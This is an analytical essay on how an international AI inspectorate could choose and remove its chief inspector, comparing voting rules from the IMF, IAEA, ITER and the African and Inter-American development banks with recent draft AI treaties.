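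In September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving a Council of Europe group, which it had joined in 2000, that monitors whether its members follow anti-corruption standards. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) described this as the latest step in a shift away from global groups. This exit is especially relevant to an AI inspectorate, which would also monitor its members, because inspections of their data centres would be far more intrusive.

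Institutions missing from the January list may not be safe either, because the government's review was still going on. *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says* (Watkins, 2026) quotes Rubio's promise that "We will never put international order above US interests".

On this evidence, extra votes are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep the United States in an organisation. The United States seems to care more about whether the organisation does something it wants. An AI inspectorate would let it see inside Chinese data centres, which is probably a stronger reason to join than a few more percentage points of the vote.

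### A council of two

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft agreement in which the two leading powers run the inspections. Any country could join, but an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern. The council would set the budget, approve challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspicious sites) and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General would run the technical body that tracks AI chips and coordinates the checks on how countries use them.

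The council makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and if the members disagree, nothing changes. Each member therefore has a veto, unlike at the Fund, where a director who insists on a vote can still lose. Both governments would thus have to accept any candidate for Director-General.

The council can also recall the Director-General. The draft sets no separate threshold for this, but a recall is an active step, so the same rule presumably applies. If a Director-General embarrassed China, it could not remove him or her without American agreement, and the United States would likewise need China's agreement. The Fund's head has less protection, since a majority there can dismiss the head at any time.

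The protection lasts only until the first term ends, because a second term would again need both governments' consent. A head serving a second term would have no further term to lose, so we might expect the most awkward findings to come out then.

If the two governments could not agree on a Director-General, the post would stay empty, because the article that creates it does not provide for an acting head. The technical limits would also stay as they were, since only the Director-General can propose changes to them. In an emergency, the Director-General can change some limits alone for thirty days, but nobody could do this while the post was vacant.

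Frozen limits would gradually become too loose. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a two-year vacancy, a run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing when the vacancy began. The increase might be smaller because the draft also bans the research behind these savings, but a government that wanted looser limits would still have a reason to reject every candidate.

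Challenge inspections raise a similar problem. If approving one counts as a proactive decision, and no more specific rule applies, each power could veto inspections of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring written approval from on-site American and Chinese government inspectors for any training run of more than 10²² operations. The Director-General therefore matters less than if the inspectorate employed all the inspectors itself.

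The council could admit more members, but each would bring another veto. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of accepting a given candidate, independently of the others. Two members would both accept 64% of the time, and five would all accept only 33% of the time.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has much of the same wording but a very different council. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, each with one vote. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take two thirds of the votes cast, or ten if everyone voted. The ten elected members could therefore dismiss the Director-General even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all objected, which those five governments are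 very unlikely to accept.

### A majority for the United States

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) would give the United States 52% of the votes, but in an organisation for building AI rather than inspecting it. Nine founding countries would pay companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project.

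Votes would follow equity, as in a company. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and the plan reserves 10% for countries that follow the project's basic rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would not get votes.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty omits this requirement.

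The omission could matter a great deal. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, or exactly two thirds. It could then make even major decisions alone under the treaty text, but would still need five other founders under the summary.

The draft treaty does not mention a head. Appointing one is not on its list of major decisions, so the default rule would presumably let the United States choose alone. Choosing the company that builds the AI is on the list, and in a project like this that might well matter more than who the head is.

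MacAskill defends the American majority as realistic because he thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AGI without partners. He would also limit that majority's power by giving every founder a switch that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, decrypting the finished model would require two thirds of the founders.

His argument for 52% does not apply well to an inspectorate. A country that pays for half of a project has a selfish reason to want it run well, as the Fund's creditors do, but an inspected state has no such reason.

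### How nuclear and fusion organisations appoint their heads

The IAEA reserves board seats for technologically advanced states but gives every board member one vote. Under its statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight regions that the ten do not cover. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22.

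The board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. A candidate needs two thirds of the board, or 24 votes, which the 22 elected members cannot reach without votes from the advanced states. Twelve votes are enough to block a candidate, so the 13 advanced states could do that if they stayed together, but they could not appoint anyone by themselves.

The 2019 IAEA contest shows how much the threshold can matter. In one October ballot, the IAEA (2019) reported 17 votes for Cornel Feruta of Romania and 16 for Rafael Grossi of Argentina. Feruta would have won under the Fund's rule, which requires a majority of the votes cast. But the IAEA required two thirds, so voting continued. Grossi led a later ballot by 20 to 14 and finally won by 24 to 10. Some members might have voted differently if the first of these ballots could have decided the contest. Grossi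 had American support from early on, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog picks Argentina's Grossi as next chief*, but he still had to win over many other countries.

A serious weakness of the IAEA as a model for AI is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, China or the other three recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Those countries can more easily accept a single vote in an organisation that mostly inspects others. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a closer parallel, because the United States joined even though each member has one vote and inspectors would monitor the destruction of American stocks.

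ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, weights its members' votes. Europe has 45.6% and the other six members, including the United States and China, have about 9.1% each. But the founding agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity to appoint or replace the Director-General or extend their term. If a simple majority of the weighted votes were enough, Europe would need only one partner to choose the Director-General. The term is five years, and the council can extend it once by up to five more.

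The members traded the post of Director-General even though the appointment required unanimity. According to the European Commission, Europe promised Japan, which had lost the contest to host the reactor, a special position in the project that included support for a Japanese nominee for Director-General. The first two heads were Japanese. The exchange resembles the convention at the Fund and the Bank.

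| Organisation or proposal | Who appoints the head | Agreement needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Both |
| If Anyone Builds It | Council of 15, one vote each | Two thirds |
| Forethought's AGI project | Not specified | Presumably a simple majority, so the United States alone |
| IAEA | Board of 35, one vote each | Two thirds, then the General Conference |
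| ITER | Council of seven | All seven |

The United States and China both belong to the IAEA and ITER, and neither can impose a head on either organisation. This suggests that the participation argument justifies less than it first seems to. To feel safe, a government needs to be able to block a hostile candidate, which a veto or a share of the seats can allow, but it does not need enough votes to appoint its own. However, vetoes also make it easier to keep an inspectorate timid.

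### What countries with little compute could object

Most countries have almost no AI chips and would have little or no say under these designs. Yet Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that no country can keep the harm from advanced AI within its borders. Scher and colleagues also think that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, which weakens the case for a council of only two members.

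Smaller countries would also have to obey rules they could not vote on. Under the draft, a Brazilian university would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to run 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half a million dollars' worth, for much more than a week. Brazil could speak at a council meeting only if the two members invited it. If it stayed out of the agreement, it would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

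The usual reply is that an unfair inspectorate that works would protect these countries better than a fair one that the United States and China ignore. MacAskill argues similarly for his own project, conceding that a small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but suggesting it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Scher and colleagues suggest that other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining.

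This reply is strong against a demand for strictly equal votes, but it justifies only the concessions that the powers really need, and governments have every reason to exaggerate their needs during negotiations. Security and access to AI are also no substitute for a say in who leads the inspections. A country could receive both and still be unable to object to a chief inspector who overlooked a dangerous project.

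Small countries' cooperation also matters, because chips pass through them and some, such as Malaysia, host data centres for foreign companies. If weighted voting is associated with lower compliance, a government without a say might not search very hard for undeclared chips on its territory. The participation argument therefore also supports giving these countries some votes, though each has much less to withhold than the United States or China.

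The other democracies might get more by negotiating together, and MacAskill advises them to form a coalition before they approach the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make such a coalition hard to ignore, because American companies depend on them for equipment and parts to make AI chips. Most African and Latin American countries have nothing comparable to offer, so their votes in an inspectorate might depend on whether richer countries were willing to bargain on their behalf.

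## Voting rules that limit the largest members

Countries with few AI chips could bargain hard for votes in an inspectorate and still have little influence over who runs it. Their influence would depend largely on how the treaty counts votes, whether one majority is enough to elect a head, and how easily the largest members can dismiss the winner.

### Three ways to count the same ballots

The Fund has no published rule for a board split between three candidates, as in the example from Mayer and Napel with candidates A, B and C. They consider three ways to pick a winner:

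- **Plurality:** the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.
- **Runoff:** if nobody has a majority, the top two face each other in a second ballot.
- **Copeland:** the board compares the candidates two at a time, and whoever wins the most comparisons takes the post.

The second and third methods depend on the directors' second choices, which the example leaves open. Suppose A's supporters prefer C to B, and everyone else has A as their second choice. Each method then elects a different person:

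| Method | Result | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | B 40.43, C 30.66, A 28.91 | B |
| Runoff | C 59.57, B 40.43 | C |
| Copeland | A beats B by 59.57 to 40.43 and C by 69.34 to 30.66 | A |

To see who gains from each method in general, Mayer and Napel scored every director in their simulated elections with random preferences. A director scored 1 if her favourite won, 0.5 if her second choice won and 0 if her last choice won. A director with no votes would average 0.5.

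| Director | Vote share (%) | Plurality | Copeland | Runoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.47 | 0.8226 | 0.8108 | 0.7985 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 0.5796 | 0.5903 | 0.5915 |
| Argentina's constituency | 1.59 | 0.5196 | 0.5232 | 0.5238 |

The American director does best under plurality and worst with a runoff, while the reverse is true for the other 23 directors. A runoff helps those 23 by giving directors whose candidate has dropped out a chance to unite against someone they dislike. The Japanese director's last choice, for example, wins 28.0% of the time under plurality and 25.4% with a runoff. A runoff doesn't help them elect their favourites, though. The Japanese director's favourite wins about 44% of the time under either method.

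These differences are small, but so are the effects of most quota reforms. In the simulation, switching to a runoff reduces the United States' influence by more than a change of one percentage point in vote share would alter any director's. Apart from China's large increase, none of the quota changes that took effect in 2016 had as large an effect. The Fund's board could probably adopt a runoff as part of its selection procedure without the 85% majority that a change in quotas requires.

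The simulation leaves out real alliances and assumes that directors vote honestly. In a real contest, plurality voting might help a united Europe most, because it is a larger bloc than the United States.

The counting method would matter in an inspectorate with votes based on contributions. Suppose the United States and China support one candidate with 42% of the votes, Europe and the rest of the world support another with 40%, and the nine other states with large data centres support a third with 18%. Under plurality, the candidate backed by the United States and China wins. In a runoff, the nine states decide the winner. If votes were allocated by compute, the counting method would make no difference, because the American candidate would start with 72%.

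### How a double majority works

A double majority makes the largest members look for support outside their own group. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) has the simplest version. Under its agreement (EBRD, 2025), a candidate for president needs the support of a majority of the members, and those members must also hold a majority of all votes, which depend on each member's shares in the bank.

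The other two regional banks use the same first test but apply the second only to members from the region:

| Bank | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBRD | Majority of all votes | Majority of all members |
| Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) | Majority of all votes | At least 15 of the 28 members in the Americas |
| African Development Bank | Majority of all votes | Majority of the African members' votes |

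The last column does not show that the two banks count votes differently in the second test. The IDB gives each country in the Americas, including the United States and Canada, equal weight in that test. The African bank's founding agreement, in the Irish Statute Book, weights votes in both tests, so Nigeria counts for much more than a small African shareholder even among African members.

A group has to pass both tests to appoint a president, but it can block a candidate by making them fail either one.

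These banks differ from the Fund in two other ways that limit the largest members. Their governors elect the president, so each country casts its own votes. Under this system, Spain would not have had to support Carstens in 2011, because it would not have shared a vote with Mexico. A candidate also needs a majority of all votes, not just of the votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

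Bretton Woods Project's *What is the 'gentleman's agreement'?* describes a 2011 letter in which civil society groups asked the Fund to adopt a double majority, which would require the winner to have a majority of both votes and member countries. Under that rule, Lagarde would have had to campaign in many countries whose votes made no difference under the existing rule.

### The African Development Bank in 2025

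The African bank has 81 members, 54 of them African, according to The Standard's *Mauritanian candidate on track to become Africa's next 'super banker'* (2025). On 29 May 2025 its governors chose among five candidates. The leading two were Samuel Maimbo, a Zambian official at the World Bank, and Sidi Ould Tah, a former Mauritanian economy minister who had run an Arab development bank for ten years.

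SENE (2025), in *Analyse du vote pour l'élection du président de la Banque africaine*, breaks down the results of each round:

| Round | Candidate | All votes (%) | African votes (%) | Other votes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maimbo | 40.4 | 26.6 | 60.3 |
| 1 | Tah | 33.2 | 47.0 | 13.3 |
| 2 | Maimbo | 36.7 | 18.8 | 62.5 |
| 2 | Tah | 48.4 | 68.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | Maimbo | 20.3 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
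| 3 | Tah | 76.2 | 72.4 | 81.7 |

Under plurality, Maimbo would have won in the first round with about a quarter of the African votes.

A simple majority of all votes would have protected African members better, but not completely. In the first round, Maimbo won 26.6% of the African votes, 60.3% of the others and about 40.4% overall, which implies that African members held about 59% of all votes. If every member from outside Africa had supported him in the second round, he would have had 41% of all votes from them and another 11% from African members, since he won 18.8% of the African votes. The second test prevented him from winning with that 52% while more than four fifths of the African votes went to his rivals.

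The first test also had an effect. In the second round, Tah had more than two thirds of the African votes but was 1.6 percentage points short of half of all votes and needed more support from outside Africa.

Tah got it in the third round. Financial Afrik's *BAD, les dessous d'un sacre* (2025) reported that the United States, Japan and Canada switched to him, and that Washington had privately told him the day before the vote that it might do so if he gained momentum. SENE credits the outside members with the wisdom to accept Africa's choice. They also had little alternative, because further opposition would only have prolonged the contest. Tah's African supporters could have blocked every other candidate for as long as they stayed together.

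The founding agreement does not also require a majority of the votes from outside Africa, although African Business' *Sidi Ould Tah elected as African Development Bank president* (2025) described the rule that way. Such a requirement would have given the members from outside Africa a veto of their own.

Double majorities can take a long time to produce a winner, although the 2025 election was the fastest in the bank's history. Akinwumi Adesina needed six rounds in 2015, and an earlier president, Omar Kabbaj, needed 14, according to Financial Afrik. Donald Kaberuka won in the seventh round in 2005, with 78.8% of all votes and 68.2% of the African votes, according to Central Banking's *Rwandan Fin Min named to African Development Bank* (2005). These presidents started with broad support, but such delays would do more harm at an inspectorate, where a vacancy could stop inspections.

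### The Inter-American Development Bank in 2020

The IDB's double majority did not stop its most powerful member, the United States, from getting its own candidate elected president. All four presidents since 1960 had been Latin American, by a custom much like the convention at the Fund and the World Bank. The United States broke that custom in June 2020 by nominating Mauricio Claver-Carone, an adviser to President Trump.

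Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica tried to delay the election for IDB president, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Claver-Carone promises to unify region after winning IDB vote* (2020). But other governments in the region, including Colombia's and Brazil's, quickly supported the American candidate, Mauricio Claver-Carone, as Devex's *Mauricio Claver-Carone overcomes regional opposition to become first American IDB president* reported. The vote went ahead on 12 September with Claver-Carone as the only candidate.

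He passed both tests easily. BSS's *Trump advisor elected to head Inter-American Development Bank* (2020) reported that he won the support of 30 governors, 23 of them from the region, where he needed 15. It also reported that he won 66.8% of all votes, citing an unnamed source in Washington. The report calls the 23 countries South American, but they must be from the Americas as a whole. The bank has 28 members there, and The Tico Times' *Trump succeeds in making advisor Mauricio Claver-Carone president of the IDB* (2020) lists five that abstained: Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago.

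The double majority did force the United States to find at least 14 other supporters in the region, and it found 22. A rule like this lets a group of countries block an outsider they don't want, but it can't preserve a custom that most of them are willing to give up.

Requiring a majority of countries also changes which governments are worth persuading. Mexico counted for no more under this requirement than a small Caribbean island. A large member can therefore concentrate on small ones, some of which may depend on it for aid or trade. No public evidence shows that this decided the 2020 election, but an inspectorate with a similar rule would face the same risk.

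The IDB also requires members with three quarters of all votes to take part in the election, so a group with more than a quarter of the votes can block it by staying away. If the 66.8% figure is right, the members that did not vote for Claver-Carone held 33.2%, and the election would have been invalid if they had all stayed away. This would have required much better coordination than they managed, and it would have left the bank without a new president.

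Members have no choice when only one candidate is left, however the votes are counted. The World Bank had a second nominee in 2019, Ziad Hayek of Lebanon, but he withdrew and blamed pressure from "other governments", according to the Bretton Woods Project.

### What these rules would do in an inspectorate

The inspectorate example has five groups of members: the United States, China, Europe, nine other states with large data centres, and the rest of the world. The table applies several rules to this example, with votes based on compute because that basis gives one country the most control. It covers the case in which all 193 members of the United Nations join and a majority means a majority of all votes.

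| Rule | Can appoint alone | Can block alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | United States | United States |
| Majority of votes and of members | Nobody | United States, and the rest of the world if united |
| Simple majority with a 40% cap | Nobody | Nobody |
| Simple majority with 35% basic votes | Nobody | Nobody |
| 85% of votes | Nobody | United States |
| 95% of votes | Nobody | United States, China, and the nine states if united |
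| Simple majority, no American or Chinese head | United States | United States |

A double majority requires a majority of both votes and members. The United States would have 72% of the votes but would be only one of 193 members, so it would need the support of 96 other countries to appoint a chief inspector. The other countries would have only 28% of the votes, so they could not appoint one without the United States. The rule would therefore reduce American control over the appointment to a veto.

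China would get much less from this rule. The United States and 96 small countries could appoint someone whom China and all of Europe opposed, so a double majority alone would probably not persuade China to join.

With contribution weights, neither power would have a veto. Europe, the nine states and the rest of the world have 58% of the votes and 191 of the members, so they could appoint a head even if both powers objected. The United States, Europe and the nine states have 66% of the votes but only 38 members, so they would need 59 countries from the rest of the world. The rest of the world could therefore block any appointment if it stayed united.

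Requiring a majority of all votes would also make collusion harder, because the United States and China could no longer win with their combined 42% when others abstained. They would need other members who together hold more than 8% to support their candidate openly.

The treaty could instead apply the second test to a chosen group, as the African and Inter-American banks do. The closest equivalent of their regional members would be countries without large data centres, which depend on the inspections for their safety but have little to inspect. They could reject a candidate they considered too close to the leading AI powers. The treaty might also reassure those powers by giving them a separate test. But if that group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

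### Capping the largest members' votes

A cap limits any member's share of the votes, however much it contributes or builds. A 40% cap on the United States, like Intelsat's, would end American control of the example inspectorate under a simple majority. If the other members divided the remaining 60% in proportion to their compute, China would have 21%, Europe 11%, the nine states 24% and the rest of the world 4%. The United States could appoint someone with the support of any one of China, Europe or the nine states, but it could not block a candidate whom all the other members supported.

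The same cap would work less well with a two-thirds majority. The United States could no longer appoint anyone alone, but it could veto any candidate, because the other members' 60% would fall short of two thirds. If a candidate needs a share q of the votes, any member with more than 1 − q can block alone. To prevent a veto as well, the cap must be no higher than a third with a two-thirds majority, or 15% with an 85% majority.

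A lower cap can give a lot of influence to countries that vote together. Suppose votes followed contributions and no country could have more than 10%. The United States and China would drop to 10% each, while Europe would rise from 26% to 36%, because none of its 28 countries would reach the cap. By voting together, they could then block any candidate under a two-thirds rule. To prevent this, a treaty would have to cap groups as well, and governments could easily deny that they were acting as a group.

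A country already at the cap would gain no votes by building more chips, which removes one of the worst incentives created by weighting votes by compute. But its companies could still increase friendly states' votes by building data centres there.

The main drawback of a cap is that it could discourage the largest members from taking part. The United States would give up 32 percentage points under a 40% cap, and more under a lower one. Some existing banks instead guarantee certain members a minimum share. The EBRD's agreement, in the version on the Justice Laws Website, forbids share sales to new members that would leave the European Community's countries and institutions without a majority of the bank's capital. The IDB's agreement likewise protects its largest shareholder's voting power, according to Overheid.nl's *Overeenkomst tot oprichting van de Interamerikaanse Ontwikkelingsbank* (1959).

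### Giving every member more basic votes

Basic votes also shift votes from the largest members to the smallest, but an inspectorate would need far more of them than the Fund has. If basic votes made up a fraction b of the total, the American share under compute weights would be

72% × (1 − b) + 100% × b / 193.

The United States' share of the vote falls below two thirds when basic votes make up about 7.5% of the total, and below half when they make up about 31%. With 35% basic votes, the United States would have 47%. Under a simple majority rule, it could then neither appoint nor block anyone alone, although the support of any one other group would give it a majority. Under a two-thirds rule, it would keep its veto until basic votes reached about 54%.

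Most basic votes would go to countries with hardly any AI chips. If basic votes made up 35% of the total, these countries' combined share would rise from 2% to 29%. With contribution weights, where no country starts with a majority, basic votes would mainly strengthen these same countries. If half of all votes were basic, they would together hold 47%, compared with about 11% for the United States and 10% for China.

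The drawbacks are much the same as with a double majority. The leading AI powers would have less reason to join, and the votes of small states would become more attractive to buy. A high share of basic votes might be worse in this respect, because a government could win with the support of many small states and hardly any large ones, whereas a double majority would still require a majority by weight.

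The treaty should fix basic votes as a percentage of all votes. The African Development Bank gives each member a fixed 625 basic votes and the Inter-American Development Bank gives each 135, so basic votes become a smaller part of the total when members get votes from new shares, as happened at the World Bank before 2012.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold can stop the largest member from appointing a head alone, but it gives that member, and eventually others, a veto. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could still appoint the chief inspector alone under a two-thirds rule. At 75% it would need a partner, but the other members still couldn't appoint anyone without it. Above 90%, China could block candidates too, so the two rivals could veto each other's choices.

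With contribution weights, neither the United States nor China could appoint a friendly head even under the original threshold, so raising it would not remove any such control. A threshold above 78% would give the United States a veto, and one above 80% would give China a veto as well, which might persuade them to join.

Two thirds is a more reasonable compromise with these weights, and the IAEA requires the same majority of its board. The United States and China together could still block every candidate, since the other members have only 58% of the vote. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, limits this kind of blocking. Proposals there normally need the support of countries with 65% of the EU's population, but according to Forethought, a proposal that falls short is blocked only if at least four members oppose it. The three largest countries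 therefore can't block a proposal by themselves.

An inspectorate could copy this rule, but requiring only four opponents for a veto would be too few, because the United States and China would need just two small allies. Requiring twenty would make a veto much harder to organise, though the two powers might then object that the treaty had taken away their protection against a hostile inspector.

Another way to avoid deadlock is to lower the threshold after a deadline, as Intelsat did for some decisions after 60 days. If votes were weighted by contribution, the treaty might require two thirds at first and a simple majority later. But the United States and Europe, with 48% between them, would have little reason to compromise with China, because they could wait for the deadline and then find a few small partners. An acting head with full power to order inspections would be safer, provided that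 no single government could choose that person.

### Barring American and Chinese nationals

The African bank's agreement requires its president to come from an African member state. The IDB had only a custom, and a written rule would have excluded Claver-Carone. An inspectorate could similarly bar nationals of its largest members, or of the countries with the most compute, from leading it.

Such a bar would not affect which members could win a vote. With compute weights and a simple majority, the United States could still choose anyone from 191 other countries and block any other candidate. The African election shows how outsiders can support a candidate even when they cannot supply one. Members from outside Africa gave 60% of their votes to Maimbo in the first round, and many later helped to elect Tah. Loans from the Fund also seem to have followed American interests under European heads.

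The bar could still be useful. A chief inspector from a third country would be less likely to expect a later career in the government being inspected, or to have family in that country who might be pressured. The bar would also prevent the United States and China from taking turns in the top job, though they could still divide the deputies' posts between them.

Barring nationals of the largest members would leave fewer candidates. Many people with experience of the largest AI systems are American or Chinese, and some of the best might be unable to apply. This may be acceptable, since third countries have experts too and a chief inspector can hire technical staff from anywhere. The treaty would also need a rule for people with several nationalities, like Mark Carney. Past work for the largest members' governments or AI companies might be a greater worry than citizenship, and a bar based only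 on nationality would not exclude people with that background.

### When removal is easier than appointment

A balanced appointment rule does little to limit the largest member if that member can dismiss whoever is appointed. Suppose the inspectorate weights votes by compute and requires a double majority to appoint its head, but only a simple majority of the weighted votes to dismiss them. The United States could not appoint anyone without the support of 96 other countries, but it could use its 72% of the votes to dismiss any head it disliked, and keep doing so until the others offered someone it wanted.

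The IDB began with different tests for electing and removing its president. Under the original 1959 agreement, published by the OAS, election required a majority of governors as well as a majority of votes, but removal required only a majority of votes. The later text on Overheid.nl also requires a majority of the regional members' votes for removal. This added test still differs from the one for election, which counts each regional member equally. Small countries whose support was essential to electing a president might therefore be unable to stop larger ones from removing that president.

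The African bank uses the same two majorities for removal as for election. At least five governors, representing at least five constituencies, must ask for a meeting before the board can consider suspending a president. If the governors suspend or remove the president, they must appoint an acting president or elect a successor. An inspectorate could use a similar rule to keep inspections going.

The EBRD makes its president harder to remove than to elect, requiring two thirds of the governors and two thirds of all votes for removal. If an inspectorate adopted this rule and weighted votes by compute, the United States would need 128 other countries to dismiss the head. But the rule would also protect bad chief inspectors. If votes were weighted by contributions, the United States and China could use their 42% of the votes to keep a timid head in office even if every other member wanted a replacement.

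Renewable terms create the same problem less visibly. If a second term needs two thirds of the votes, members with a little over one third can block a head's reappointment without proving misconduct. If votes were weighted by contribution, the United States and China could do this together, however hard the treaty made dismissal. A single, longer term would avoid this, and would also require a timid head protected by two powers to leave on a fixed date.
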